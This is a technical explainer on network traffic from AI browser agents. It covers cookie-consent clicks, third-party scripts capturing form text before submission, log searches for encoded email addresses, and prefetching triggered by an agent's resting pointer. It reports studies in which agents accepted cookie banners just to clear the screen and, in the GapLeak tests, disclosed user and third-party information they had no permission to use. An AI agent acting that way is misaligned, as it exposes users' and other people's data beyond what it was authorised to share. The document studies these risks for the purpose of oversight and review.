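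A video of such a session may show the agent pressing "Accept all" on the cookie banner, but not the scripts from a dozen domains that load when it opens the next page. If the agent dismisses the banner and follows a link between two screenshots, the screenshots don't show which option it chose, since the next page looks the same whether it accepted or rejected the cookies.

### How much of the extra tracking comes from consent

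The click log is good evidence that accepting cookies brings in more scripts. The comparison is within the same sites, and the c15t documentation describes a mechanism that would produce this result. Part of the gap may be due to order, though. Banners usually appear at the start of a visit, when the log contains few domains, so the next page is more likely to add new ones than the sixth or seventh page is.

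It is harder to say how much consent contributed to the ratios of 1.5 and 1.7 in the main comparison. Blocking explains little of the difference, although websites sometimes block automated visitors and a blocked crawler would see fewer trackers. The ratios were still 1.47 and 1.62 on pages that blocked neither visitor. When the researchers switched an ordinary crawler to Patchright, automation software that is harder to detect, blocking on internal pages fell by 6.4 percentage points, but the number of trackers hardly changed.

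Pages with consent-management software made up 28% of the pages compared but accounted for 62% to 65% of the additional tracker organisations, which suggests that consent was one cause of the difference. On the other pages, the agents still recorded 1.29 to 1.42 times as many organisations as the crawler, so there must also have been another cause.

The agents' logs covered a median of about 20 to 24 seconds per page, and the crawler's only 7 to 8. Sakib and colleagues tested whether longer visits alone could raise the number of tracker organisations recorded, using another crawler that had no AI model. They made it click on links with simulated mouse movements. This lengthened its visits from 13.4 to 20.9 seconds and roughly doubled its interactions with pages, but the crawler recorded no more tracker organisations than before.

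The comparison with people is less clear. The researchers recruited 26 adults and asked each to browse 15 assigned sites naturally. On pages that both an agent and a participant visited, browser-use recorded 1.71 times as many tracker organisations as the participants, and SuperScraper 1.76 times as many. But the participants' logs covered a median of only 5 to 7 seconds per page. When the researchers cut each agent's log to the length of the matching human visit, browser-use's ratio fell to 0.95, which was not a statistically significant difference. SuperScraper's fell to 1.28, so it still recorded more tracker organisations than the participants did.

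This could mean that the agents recorded more because they stayed longer, but the cut may also have removed the effects of consent. Browser-use took a median of 12.8 seconds per step in the crawl that logged its clicks, so on a site's first page, a cut after about seven seconds would often come before the agent had clicked the consent banner. Extra time probably also has more effect after consent, since advertising scripts need some seconds to load once a visitor has accepted them. This would explain why extra time made no difference for a crawler that clicked only on links.

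Further comparisons with the crawler at the same addresses also give conflicting results. Among pages where both were still recording after two seconds, browser-use had encountered 2.23 times as many organisations as the crawler in the first two seconds. Consent carried over from earlier pages could explain this, because the crawler opened every address in a fresh browser session. But among the 640 pages where both were still recording after 20 seconds, the ratio was 1.04. Those pages are a small and unusual group. The researchers also measured each visit up to its last recorded event, so busy trackers alone can make a visit count as long.

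A cleaner test would vary only the consent choice. *The Internet with Privacy Policies* (2021) came close with a crawler called Priv-Accept, which loaded a page once to fill the browser's cache, loaded it again to measure it, then clicked the accept button and measured it once more. Nobody appears to have run a test in which a current AI agent accepts on some visits and rejects on others at random.

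### Other agents and other instructions

The consent counts come from a single small model in one framework. Leading agents in late 2026 use far more capable models, which may read banners more carefully or follow a privacy policy set by their developer. The instruction to dismiss overlays probably affected the counts too, because the accept button is often the quickest way to remove a banner. An agent told to reject optional cookies might have produced very different numbers. However, Sakib and colleagues cite an experiment by Saito and colleagues (2026) in which agents also frequently accepted banners in controlled settings.

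The crawl's location could have the opposite effect. It ran from the United States, where consent banners are less common than in the European Union. An agent in Germany or France would see more banners, and accepting them might add more trackers.

The agents found 82% to 87% of the tracker organisations that the human participants met on the same pages, but about half of what the agents recorded did not appear in the participants' logs. This suggests that an agent's traffic is a poor guide to what the user's own browsing would have caused, although the researchers did not log what the participants chose on the banners. If a user complains that a company received data about a visit, the operator can't dismiss the complaint by saying that the user would have met the same trackers anyway.

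Sakib and colleagues recommend that agent software treat consent as an explicit choice under the user's control, not as a side effect of clearing the screen. Before the current generation of agents, *CookieEnforcer* (Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) described a system that works out which clicks will disable all non-essential cookies. It found the right steps in 91% of cases. *The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) proposes an agent that makes routine consent choices from a profile of the user's preferences, refers unclear or risky cases to the user and keeps its reasoning for later review. If the user's preference is on record, a reviewer can at least check it against the button the agent visibly pressed, and then use a network log to check whether the site loaded the trackers anyway.

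## Form text collected before anyone presses Submit

Most of the beacons described so far report what a visitor did. Some scripts also collect what the visitor typed into a form, even if nobody submits it. In the insurance example, the agent closed the tab without submitting the form. Another company may still have received the email address or the deleted phone number, depending on the scripts in the page and how the agent's software put the text into the fields.

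### How a script captures a field

Websites often load scripts from other companies, called third-party scripts, for advertising, analytics or customer support. If a site includes such a script directly in its page, the script can read the page as freely as the site's own code can. It can listen for events on any field, including the "input" and "blur" events that autosave uses. It can also listen for "keydown", which occurs when someone presses a key, and "change", which, according to MDN's *Element*, occurs only when the value is committed, for example when the user leaves the field.

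An advertising company could capture email addresses like this:

```
const email = document.querySelector("input[type=email]");

email.addEventListener("blur", async () => {
  const address = email.value.trim().toLowerCase();
  const hash = await sha256(address);
  navigator.sendBeacon("//tracker.example/match", hash);
});
```

When the user leaves the email field, the script reads the address, converts it to lower case and computes its hash, a fixed-length string that works like a fingerprint of the text. (Here "sha256" stands for a short function that computes the hash.) The script then sends the hash in a beacon, and nothing on the screen changes.

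The same email address always produces the same hash, so two companies can tell they are dealing with the same person without sharing the address itself. Senol, Acar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leaky Forms* that email addresses suit this purpose because people keep them for years and use them on many sites and devices. Hashing gives the user little protection, since anyone with a long list of addresses can hash them all and look for a match.

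A script can also read the fields without listening for typing, for example when the page closes.

### Marketing, session replay and checks that a form needs

Form-abandonment capture lets a company contact people who started a form but left without submitting it. Senol and colleagues built a crawler that typed a different email address on each website and never submitted a form. In the six weeks after the desktop crawls, 88 sites sent 290 emails to these addresses, mostly to offer a discount or invite the recipient back.

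Other companies use the address to recognise a visitor. The advertising company Taboola told the researchers that it sometimes collected hashed addresses before submission to personalise advertisements, and kept them for up to 13 months. It said it did so only with the user's consent, but the researchers found cases where it collected them without consent. Trello and FiveThirtyEight said they hadn't known that scripts on their sites were collecting addresses before submission, and they ended the collection.

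Meta's Pixel sent hashed email addresses from 17 of the sites the crawler visited from the EU, through an optional feature that captures customer details from forms. The crawler hadn't pressed a submit button on any of them. Senol and colleagues believe that Meta's script treated clicks on unrelated buttons as submissions, and an agent's click on an unrelated button could presumably send form data in the same way.

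Session-replay scripts record a visitor's typing, clicks and scrolling so that the site's owner can watch the visit later. (Microsoft's Copilot Studio uses "session replay" to mean a recording of an agent.) Companies that supply these scripts usually try to exclude sensitive fields, but their filters can fail. FullStory's documentation describes such exclusions, but in *Every Keystroke You Make*, Munir, Demir and colleagues (2025) found that its script sent email addresses and phone numbers.

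Senol and colleagues also found trackers collecting passwords on 52 sites, apparently by accident. On 50 of them, the tracker was Yandex Metrica, a Russian analytics service with a session-replay feature. Its code was meant to filter out password fields, but the filter failed on some sites, almost all of them built with React, a popular library for web pages. Yandex released a fix after the researchers reported the problem.

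Earlier research also found that some session-replay scripts recorded passwords after the "Show password" button turned the password field into an ordinary text field. An agent that presses this button to check its typing could expose a password in the same way.

Some forms need to send text early to work. An address lookup sends a partly typed postcode to another company, which returns a list of matching addresses. A sign-up form may check whether a username is free. Some of the passwords that Senol and colleagues saw leaving a page went to services that rate password strength. In a log, these requests can look much like tracking, because in both cases another company receives typed text before submission. The response often helps tell them apart. If it contains addresses that then appear below the postcode field, the request had an obvious use, and because the list is visible, it is not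 a background request.

What leaves the insurance page depends on which of these scripts it contains, assuming that the script detects the agent's typing:

| Script on the page | Email address | Deleted phone number |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the email field when the agent leaves it | Sent | Not sent |
| Reads every field as the page closes | Sent | Not sent |
| Looks up addresses from the postcode field | Not sent | Sent |
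| Records the whole session without masking fields | Sent | Sent |

The address-lookup company receives the phone number only because the agent typed it into the wrong field. A reviewer who checks only for advertising companies would miss this.

### The 2021 crawls of 100,000 sites

Senol and colleagues ran their crawls in May and June 2021, so their figures are dated. Their crawler visited the 100,000 most popular websites, connecting from both Germany and New York. On each site it looked for an email or password field, following up to ten links to find one. It typed with simulated key presses at irregular intervals, then pressed Tab to trigger any "blur" listeners.

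Trackers received the email address, often as a hash, without form submission or consent on 1,844 sites visited from the EU and 2,950 visited from the US. The crawler found an email field on just over half of the sites. Trackers received the address on about 3% to 4% of those sites when visited from the EU and 5% to 6% when visited from the US, depending on which of two counts in the paper is the denominator.

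These figures exclude addresses sent to the site's own server or to companies the researchers didn't classify as trackers. With those included, the address left the page before submission on 4,395 sites visited from the EU and 5,518 visited from the US. Some of that traffic would be for useful checks or autosave.

The rate varied by type of site. Among sites where the crawler filled in an email field from the US, trackers received the address on 19.0% of fashion and beauty sites, 15.1% of online shops and 0.7% of government and military sites. An agent that shops for its user would therefore have encountered this capture far more often than one that fills in forms on government sites.

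Rejecting cookies made little difference. The researchers repeated the test on 7,720 sites where they had detected a consent banner, and counted the sites on which trackers received the address:

| Response to the banner | Visited from the EU | Visited from the US |
|---|---|---|
| None | 202 | 228 |
| Reject all | 201 | 199 |
| Accept all | 239 | 242 |

A video that shows an agent rejecting cookies is weak evidence that the form's text stayed on the page. However, the counts are small, and companies may have changed their scripts since 2021.

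### A newer measurement of 15,000 sites

Munir and colleagues studied how often scripts do something that might meet the definition of wiretapping in a 1967 California law. They counted a script only if it listened for key presses and sent the typed text, or an encoded or hashed form of it, to a company other than the site's owner. They did not judge whether any particular case was illegal.

The study sampled 15,000 websites, 3,000 from each of five popularity bands within the top million. The crawler ran in California and visited up to ten more pages on each site, prioritizing those with forms. It filled in the forms without submitting them and pressed keys outside any field to test whether scripts were monitoring the whole page.

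At least one script met the definition on 3.18% of the sites. Text from form fields went to other companies on 2.09% of sites, email addresses on 1.09%, phone numbers on 0.15% and passwords on 0.01%. Third-party scripts listened for key presses on many more sites (38.52% in the paper's abstract, 41.57% in its results section). A key listener in a page's code is therefore poor evidence that the page sends what someone types, since many listeners have other uses, such as keyboard shortcuts.

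Yandex and Google made up a large part of the total. Yandex's scripts met the definition on 0.80% of the sites and sent the contents of form fields at intervals while the crawler typed. Google's met it on 0.60%, through a search box that website owners can embed. That script listened only to its own search field and sent the text to fetch suggestions, so the 3.18% includes ordinary functions as well as tracking.

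### Why the true rate is probably higher

The 3.18% figure is a lower bound on the share of sites that send typed text to other companies, mainly because it counts only text collected through key listeners. Munir and colleagues also found third parties collecting form text by other means on 2,112 sites, or 14.5%, mostly with scripts that read the fields directly from the page. This figure again mixes purposes, since the collectors include the search provider Algolia and a forms service that took only email addresses, as well as Google Analytics and Yandex.

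The researchers seem to have missed some cases. They used a unique email address for each site, and 50 sites led to unsolicited email, but the crawler had caught a script that met the definition on only 3 of them. On the others, the address may have been sent in a format that the search didn't recognise, or a script may have read it without a key listener. The site's own code could also have sent the address to the site's server, which then passed it on.

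The crawler didn't click on consent banners either, so it would have missed scripts that load only after a visitor accepts cookies. Sakib and colleagues found in their click logs that agents often accept, so agents may encounter more of these scripts than the crawler did.

It is tempting to compare the 2,950 sites of 2021, about 3% of the sample, with the 1.09% of sites that sent email addresses in the newer study, and conclude that the practice has declined. The studies differ too much for that:

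| | Senol and colleagues | Munir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 100,000 most popular | 15,000 from the top million |
| Visited from | Germany and New York | California |
| Text searched for | Email addresses and passwords | Any text typed into a form |
| Recipients counted | Trackers | Any company other than the site's owner |
| Ways of reading the field | Any | Key listeners only |

*Exposed* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2025) combined the browsing histories of about 1,130 American adults from June 2022 with scans by Blacklight, a tool that types known text into forms and looks for it in the outgoing requests. Sites where Blacklight detected this kind of capture made up about 4% of the average user's visits, but 84.9% of users visited at least one within the month. The histories don't show whether people typed anything there. Agents that fill in many forms for a user would also accumulate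 exposure across visits, although their mix of sites may be quite different.

### Searching a log for a known address

Both crawls detected capture by typing known text and searching the requests for it. A reviewer can do the same with a network log, because the agent's action log usually lists what it typed. Suppose that the address in the insurance form was user@example.com. The reviewer first computes the forms in which it might appear:

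| Form | Value |
|---|---|
| Plain text | `user@example.com` |
| URL encoding | `user%40example.com` |
| Base64 | `dXNlckBleGFtcGxlLmNvbQ==` |
| SHA-256 hash | `b4c9a289323b21a01c3e940f150eb9b8c542587f1abfd8f0e1cc1ffc5e475514` |

URL encoding replaces characters that have a special meaning in URLs, and Base64 writes any data in a limited set of letters, digits and symbols. Anyone can reverse both. A hash cannot be directly turned back into the address, but the reviewer already knows the address and only needs to recognise its hash. A capital letter changes the hash completely, so it is worth hashing the address both as typed and in lower case.

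The reviewer then searches each request's address, headers and payload for these values. A simple text search is not enough, because scripts often encode a whole message at once. If a script puts the address into a small piece of JSON, `{"email":"user@example.com"}`, and applies Base64 to all of it, the result is:

```
eyJlbWFpbCI6InVzZXJAZXhhbXBsZS5jb20ifQ==
```

The Base64 value from the table does not occur in this string because Base64 works on groups of three characters, and the ten characters before the address shift the grouping. The reviewer has to decode the string and search the result. Senol and colleagues tried combinations of encodings and hashes up to three layers deep, and Munir and colleagues also tested combinations of compression and encoding.

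Some ways of encoding an email address hide it from the search. A company can add extra text, called a salt, to the address before hashing it, which produces a different hash. Senol and colleagues found one company's fixed salt written in its script, so they could add it to their search. A salt that changes with each visit would be harder to handle. Another script substituted each letter using a fixed table. The researchers discovered some of these methods only because they received emails from companies that their search had cleared.

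If a script encrypts the text with a public key and only the company holds the matching private key, even someone who reads the script cannot decrypt the text. This encryption is separate from that of the connection, so the text would still be encrypted in a log made inside the browser. A script could also send each key press in a separate request, so that no single request would contain the whole address. Very short entries cause false matches, because a house number such as "12" will turn up in many requests by chance.

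A match for a full email address or its hash is therefore strong evidence that the browser sent it, but finding no match is much weaker evidence that it didn't. As a second check, an operator can give the agent a different address for each site, such as user+insurer@example.com, if the mail provider supports these. Marketing emails sent to that address would show that it had left the form, even if the log search found nothing. They may not show who took the address because, as Munir and colleagues note, such emails often come from companies with no visible link to the site or the script.

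### How an agent's method of typing affects capture

No published study appears to have measured how often third parties capture text that AI agents enter. But documentation and tests show which events the agents' typing triggers, so one can infer which scripts would detect it.

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a test website with its own event listeners and ran seven agents on it, about 1,000 times each, to see whether a site could tell them apart. The agents booked flights, shopped and wrote forum posts. They entered text in very different ways:

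| How the text arrives | Key events | "Input" events | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key press after another | For each character | For each character | Browser Use, Manus, Skyvern (last 20 characters) |
| Pasting | None, or only those of a shortcut such as Ctrl+V | Usually one | ChatGPT Agent, Atlas, Comet |
| A script sets the value | None | None unless the script triggers one | Claude for Chrome by default, which triggers only "change" |

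These methods can change with a software update or an instruction. When the researchers told the agents to type the forum post key by key, Claude for Chrome switched to key presses, but the agents that had been pasting the text continued to paste it.

Developers who build their own agents face the same choice. Playwright recommends "fill" for most text and "pressSequentially" for pages that respond to individual keys. "pressSequentially" produces the key events of a real keyboard. According to Hyperping's *Filling Forms and Typing in Playwright*, "fill" replaces the whole value and triggers a single "input" event. Playwright's "keyboard.type" also types key by key, but it triggers only an "input" event for a character that isn't on a US keyboard.

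A script that reconstructs text from key presses could record all of user@example.com from Browser Use, but only "Ctrl" and "V" from ChatGPT Agent, which pastes text. Skyvern enters the beginning of a long text in one step and types only the last 20 characters, so the script would record the whole 16-character address but only the end of a long forum post.

Many scripts, however, use an event only as a signal to read the field. A script that reads the email field on "blur" gets the full address no matter how it was filled in, as long as the agent focused the field and then left it. A script that reads every field as the page closes doesn't need any typing events. Pasting therefore probably reduces capture by key listeners but does little to stop scripts that read the page directly, which Munir and colleagues found on far more sites.

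Both large crawls simulated key presses, so their results apply better to agents that type this way than to agents that paste. Even for typing agents, the results are only a rough guide, because agents visit different sites from the crawls, respond to consent banners and, as with autosave, may leave a mistake in a field while they wait for the model to respond.

Some agents also type text they don't keep. Wang and colleagues saw Skyvern repeatedly type an entry, delete it and type a version with the same meaning. A session-replay script could record every version, while screenshots taken afterwards would show only the last.

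### Checks that come too late

Some proposed privacy safeguards inspect a form just before the agent submits it. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a form asks for information the user hasn't supplied. The agents could access other sources, such as the user's order history or medical files, but had no permission to use them for the task. On test websites whose help text encouraged extra detail, three agent frameworks running six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed on average about 37% of the unauthorised information that the researchers measured. This information included details about other people, such as travelling companions.

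The researchers then added a separate model that checked each completed field against the material the user had provided and cleared any optional field that went beyond it. In tests with three of the models, this cut disclosure of the user's unauthorised information from 32.4% to 1.2%, and of other people's from 43.9% to 1.4%, without reducing the number of completed tasks.

The experiment measured what the forms submitted and did not test scripts that read them earlier. On a site with such a script, the script could have sent the text before the check ran, and clearing the field would not undo that. User approval has the same weakness. Cheong and colleagues note that the agent has already filled in the sensitive fields by the time it asks. A check that runs before the agent types would avoid this problem, as would following OpenAI's advice to ask before typing sensitive data.

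## Pages fetched or loaded before anyone opens them

Autosave, beacons and form capture send data about something that has already happened on the page. Browsers can also download a page before the visitor clicks a link to it, so that it opens faster. The log then contains a request for a page that the agent may never have opened.

### Four kinds of preparation

Suppose the recipe website links to a shop that sells pans. Before the browser can show the shop's page, it has to find the server, connect to it, download the page and run its scripts. It can do some or all of this before anyone clicks the link.

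With an early DNS lookup, the browser gets the numerical address of the shop's server from the Domain Name System, the internet's directory, and sends nothing to the server itself. With a preconnect, the browser also opens an encrypted connection to that server, which receives the visitor's IP address but no request for a page.

A prefetch sends a GET request for the page. According to MDN's *Speculation Rules API*, the browser downloads the body of the page but none of the images, scripts and other files the page refers to. A prerender loads all of these in an invisible tab and runs the scripts, which may then fetch more data. If the visitor clicks the link, the browser replaces the current tab with the invisible one.

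| Technique | What leaves the browser | Do the page's scripts run in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Early DNS lookup | A question about the server's address | No |
| Preconnect | The same question, and messages that open a connection | No |
| Prefetch | A GET request for the page | No |
| Prerender | Requests for the page and its files, and anything its scripts send | Yes |

Early DNS lookups and preconnects are common. Web Almanac's *Performance* uses July 2025 data from the HTTP Archive, a project that regularly loads millions of websites. In its discussion of fonts, it reports the lookups on about 24% of pages and preconnects on 22%. A connection to an outside server with no request after it is therefore poor evidence that the agent visited that server's site.

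Chrome also prepares some pages without instruction from a website. Chrome for Developers' *Prerender pages in Chrome for instant page navigations* (2022) explains that Chrome may prerender a page while someone is typing its address, if past browsing makes the destination likely. In its example, typing "sh" is enough for Chrome to prerender Google Sheets. When Chromium's developers announced the feature in 2022, they expected that users would never open some of these pages and warned that their scripts could have side effects. An agent that types addresses into the user's everyday Chrome could trigger prerendering, but a newly created profile has no browsing history on which Chrome can base a prediction.

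### Speculation rules

A website can tell the browser which pages to prepare through the Speculation Rules API. The recipe website might include this in its pages:

```
<script type="speculationrules">
{
  "prefetch": [{
    "where": {"and": [
      {"href_matches": "/*"},
      {"not": {"href_matches": "/logout"}}
    ]},
    "eagerness": "moderate"
  }]
}
</script>
```

The "where" part selects links on the current page, in this case every link to another page on the same site except the one that logs the user out. A rule can also select links by their style class, or list addresses. Replacing "prefetch" with "prerender" would make the browser load the selected pages in full.

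The "eagerness" setting determines what the browser waits for. On a desktop computer, Chrome's current settings work like this:

| Eagerness | Chrome starts when | Prefetched pages kept | Prerendered pages kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | It reads the rule, usually as the page loads | 50 | 10 |
| Eager | The pointer has been on the link for 10 milliseconds | 2 | 2 |
| Moderate | The pointer has been on the link for 200 milliseconds, or on the press if that comes first | 2 | 2 |
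| Conservative | Someone presses the mouse button on the link | 2 | 2 |

If a rule doesn't specify a setting, Chrome uses "immediate" for a list of addresses and "conservative" for links selected with "where". Before version 143, Chrome treated "eager" like "immediate", so an "eager" rule could have caused requests in an older log without any pointer movement. Phones have no hover, so Chrome uses scrolling and the position of links instead.

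Chrome keeps at most two of the pages it fetches when the pointer rests on a link, but it can request more. When the pointer rests on a third link, Chrome drops the oldest page and fetches the new one. If the pointer returns to the first link, Chrome may request that page again. An agent that moves the pointer slowly down a list of ten links could cause ten or more requests.

Chrome doesn't follow the rules in every session. It holds back when memory is short, when the user has turned off the "Preload pages" setting, and when the page is in a background tab. It prerenders pages only from the same origin unless another part of the same site opts in. It can prefetch pages from other sites, but only if the browser has no cookies for them. (A rule can also require the browser to hide the user's IP address from the other site, for which Chrome uses a private proxy.)

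In the talk *Speculations about webperf*, Pollard said that Google Search prefetches the first two results immediately and waits for a hover before fetching the others. An agent in a fresh browser has no cookies for most of the sites in the results, so under the cookie condition its browser may fetch more of these pages than the user's own browser would, even if the agent clicks nothing.

### What the server and the page can tell

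The browser marks these requests with a header called Sec-Purpose. If the pointer rests on the link to recipe 319, the request might look like this:

```
GET /recipes/319 HTTP/1.1
Host: recipes.example
Sec-Purpose: prefetch
```

For a prerender, the header's value is "prefetch;prerender". The server can use the header to count the request separately, return a different page or refuse the request. If it refuses with an error code such as 503, the browser discards the result. A 503 on a marked request may therefore mean only that the server declined to send the page early, not that the site was broken when the agent used it.

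A prefetch request sent when the pointer rests on a link can include the user's cookies for the linked site. If the site's operator keeps server logs, they could learn which links a logged-in user's pointer rested on.

The header is good evidence that the browser fetched a page in advance, but its absence doesn't mean someone opened the page. Before speculation rules existed, programmers wrote their own code to fetch pages when the pointer moved over a link, and Pollard notes that most JavaScript frameworks still offer this. If such code uses an ordinary fetch call, the browser doesn't add the header. Speculation rules don't apply to navigation within a single-page app, where scripts replace the page's contents without loading a new page, so these apps have to do their own prefetching.

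A page can check whether the browser is prerendering it by reading a property called "document.prerendering". When the visitor opens the page, a "prerenderingchange" event occurs. An analytics script can wait for this event before it reports a visit:

```
if (document.prerendering) {
  document.addEventListener("prerenderingchange",
    reportVisit, { once: true });
} else {
  reportVisit();
}
```

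Google Analytics already waits until a preloaded page is opened before it reports a visit. A script that doesn't wait may send a beacon about a visit that never took place. The analytics company would then record a false visit, the same mistake someone could make by reading the log carelessly.

The page that contains the link can't directly detect whether the browser acted on its speculation rules, according to Chrome for Developers' *Guide to implementing speculation rules for more complex sites* (2025). A rule in the page's code shows that a prefetch was possible, but the reviewer still needs the log to see whether it happened.

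### How many sites use the rules

Most sites that use speculation rules got them from the software or company that runs the site. WordPress turned them on in version 6.8. By default, it prefetches a page when a visitor starts to click a link, unless the visitor is logged in (WordPress, *Speculative Loading in 6.8*, 2025). Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for other sites, turns on a similar feature by default for customers on its free plan (Cloudflare, *Speed Brain*). Shopify, which hosts online shops, has prefetched pages when visitors press a link since June 2025 (Shopify, *Speed up navigations with the Speculation Rules API*).

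In July 2025, the Web Almanac found speculation rules on 3% of desktop home pages among the 1,000 most popular sites and on 24% among the top ten million. It suggests that WordPress may help explain the difference. Chrome counts page loads, which gives more weight to busy sites. In March 2025, WordPress put the share of Chrome page loads that rely on the rules at over 8%, and Pollard later put it at about 12%.

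*Speculation rules eagerness and the Core Web Vitals* (Karel, 2026) reports a newer crawl that found wider use of speculation rules, with 35.3% of about 221,000 sites having them in November 2026. Of the sites with rules, 87.9% waited for a press, 8.0% used "eager", 4.0% used "moderate" and 0.2% used "immediate". Almost all of the "eager" sites ran on the website builder Wix. The crawl isn't directly comparable with the Web Almanac's, and it seems to have counted only rules written into the page. Cloudflare and Shopify send theirs in a separate file named in a response header, so the true share may be higher.

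Prerendering is much rarer than prefetching. *Speculation rules posture (prefetch vs prerender) and the Core Web Vitals* (Karel, 2026) found prefetch rules on 34.3% of sites and prerender rules on 0.6%. Another 0.2% used a newer setting that starts to prerender a page but stops at the first script.

By these figures, resting the pointer on a link, or just loading the page, could trigger a fetch on about 4% of the sites in the crawl. On most of the other sites with rules, triggering a fetch would require pressing a link.

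WordPress may switch to hover-triggered prefetching on sites that store ready-made copies of their pages. westonruter, a WordPress developer, proposed this in *Speculative Loading*, but the project has postponed the change until it has data on the extra load. Meanwhile, *Changeset 62752* (westonruter, 2026) lets hosting companies change the default themselves, so a reviewer can't infer a site's setting just from knowing that it runs WordPress.

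In the discussion of that proposal, Shopify reported that prefetching on hover caused nearly four times as many advance requests as prefetching on press, for the same number of desktop page views. Since almost every press leads to a visit, this suggests that roughly three quarters of the hover requests were for pages the shopper didn't open at that moment. Shopify's total page requests rose by about 14%, which it considered acceptable. The shoppers were presumably mostly people, and the ratio for agents could be quite different.

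### Does a prefetch change anything?

A simple argument that prefetching is harmless is that a prefetch is a GET request, and GET requests don't change anything on the server.

Prefetching a page sends a GET request, which should not change anything on the server, but some websites break this rule. Prerendering also runs the page's scripts, which can send POST requests, so it can cause changes even on sites that follow the rule.

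In May 2005, Google released Web Accelerator, a free program that sped up browsing partly by fetching the pages behind links before the user clicked them. Within days, the software company 37signals warned on its blog that pages were disappearing from Backpack, its online organiser. Backpack used ordinary links for deleting things, so when the accelerator fetched the address behind one, the server carried out the deletion. Backpack used a script to ask users to confirm deletions, but the script ran only when someone clicked the link, and the accelerator fetched the address without a click.

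Programmers argued about who was at fault. The 1999 HTTP standard said that GET should only retrieve information, so Google could reasonably reply that the sites were badly built. But the sites had worked for years, partly because the search engines that followed every link weren't logged in and so didn't reach the delete links. The accelerator could reach them because it ran on the user's computer with the user's login, and an agent working in the user's account can reach them too.

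More than twenty years later, browser makers still don't assume that GET requests are safe. Chrome for Developers says that pages such as "/logout" ideally shouldn't change anything in response to a GET, "but sadly this is not uncommon on the web". Its examples tell the browser to skip links that log the user out or add an item to the cart. MDN lists other addresses that are unsafe to prefetch, including ones that change the site's language, text the user a one-time code or use up one of the user's free articles for the month.

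As WordPress points out, the argument's conclusion is still true for most pages, because pages that visitors read don't usually change anything on the site. The exceptions are mostly account, shopping cart and sign-in pages, where people also send agents to do things for them.

### Safeguards

Sites can exclude the dangerous links, as the recipe website does with "/logout", but only if the site's owner knows which links are dangerous. WordPress automatically skips addresses with a question mark followed by parameters, such as "/shop?add-to-cart=52", which covers most such links. An add-on that uses a plain address such as "/cart/add/52" needs its own exclusion. Shopify began by excluding unsafe addresses, but according to Pollard it kept finding more, so it switched to prefetching only product pages, which it knew to be safe.

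Scripts can also wait until someone opens the page. This prevents a prerendered page from sending false analytics reports or making changes too early, but it doesn't prevent actions the server takes as soon as it receives the GET request. To postpone those actions, the server has to check the Sec-Purpose header.

Cloudflare avoids the problem by answering prefetches only from cached copies of pages. If it has no copy, it returns a 503 error instead of passing the request to the site's server. Prefetching a sign-out link therefore can't sign anyone out, even if the site's owner doesn't know about speculation rules. But pages Cloudflare doesn't store, such as a user's account page, don't load any faster.

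Waiting for a press also reduces the risk because, even if the browser sends a GET that changes something, the visitor was almost certainly about to send it anyway. This is much less certain when hovering triggers the request, particularly when an agent controls the pointer.

### An agent's resting pointer

People often move the pointer across links on the way to something else, and a 200-millisecond delay filters out many of these movements. But an agent's program can move the pointer to a link, take a screenshot and wait several seconds for the model to decide what to do. The pointer stays on the link during that wait, which is long enough for a hover-triggered rule to take effect.

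An agent can hover over a link it didn't choose. If it clicks a button that opens a menu, a menu item may appear directly under the pointer, and the browser may treat that as a hover while the model is processing the new screenshot.

In the insurance example, the agent moved the pointer over several links without clicking any. If the insurer's site has a "moderate" rule and the pointer rested on "Cancel an existing policy" while the model was generating its next action, the log would contain a GET for the cancellation page, even though the agent had no plan to cancel anything. The request would do no harm on a well-built site, but it might alarm a user who read the log.

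An agent that goes straight to a click may leave the pointer on the link for only a few milliseconds before the press. In that case the press triggers the request under a "moderate" rule too. An agent that works through the page's code may not use the pointer at all:

| What the agent does | With a "moderate" rule | With a "conservative" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rests the pointer on a link and then moves away | Prefetch | No request |
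| Moves to a link and clicks at once | Prefetch on the press | Prefetch on the press |
| Presses on a link, then drags the pointer away | Prefetch | Prefetch |
| Runs a script that calls the link's click function | Ordinary request after the click | Ordinary request after the click |

These outcomes are based on Chrome's documented triggers and the events each action produces, not on tests with agents. They are for cases where the browser hasn't already fetched the page and none of Chrome's limits apply.

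The video may show the pointer on the link, but editing can hide how long it stayed there. Warp's recorder cuts the stretches in which the agent is planning, when the pointer is most likely to rest on something. A pointer trail can help a reviewer match a request to a link, but the reviewer needs the original timing to check whether the pointer was there for 200 milliseconds.

### Requests without clicks, and clicks without requests

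Prefetching can mislead a reviewer who tries to match the log to the agent's clicks. Suppose that an agent is choosing between two recipes on a site with a "moderate" prefetch rule:

| Time | What the agent does | What the browser sends |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:04.0 | Rests the pointer on recipe 319 | GET /recipes/319, marked as a prefetch |
| 10:00:09.0 | Rests the pointer on recipe 320 | GET /recipes/320, marked as a prefetch |
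| 10:00:12.5 | Clicks on recipe 320 | No new request for the page |
| 10:00:12.6 | Waits as recipe 320 opens | GET /images/320.jpg |

A reviewer who counts every page request as a visit would conclude that the agent opened both recipes, although it never opened 319. A reviewer who instead looks for a page request just after each click would miss the visit to recipe 320, because the browser requested that page three and a half seconds before the click. The only request at 10:00:12.5 is for the image.

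Chrome keeps a prefetched page for about five minutes, so the gap between the request and the click can be much longer than in this example. If a rule triggers the request when the mouse button is pressed, the gap is about 50 milliseconds for a person, according to westonruter. It can be even shorter for a program, which can press and release the button almost at once.

A prefetch doesn't load a page's images or scripts, so requests for them suggest that the agent opened the page, unless other pages use the same files. A lack of requests is weaker evidence that the agent didn't open it, because the browser may already have had copies. A prerender loads images and scripts whether or not anyone opens the page. However, Chrome doesn't load frames from other origins, such as an embedded map or video, until the page is opened, so a request for one of these is a better sign that the agent opened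 a prerendered page.

An early request can also change what the agent sees. MDN describes a product page that prerenders the shopping cart while the cart is empty. The user adds the product, opens the cart and sees the old, empty version. An agent might then add the product again and order two. The video would show an agent responding sensibly to an empty cart. A reader could tell from the log why the cart looked empty, because the GET for the cart would come before the POST that added the first item.

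An operator can avoid most of these problems by turning off "Preload pages" in Chrome's settings before the session. This stops speculation rules and Chrome's own predictions, but not prefetching by a site's own scripts. It also makes the session a less accurate test of what would happen in the user's browser, where resting the pointer on a badly built "Log out" link might still log the user out.

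## HTTP Archive logs made inside the browser

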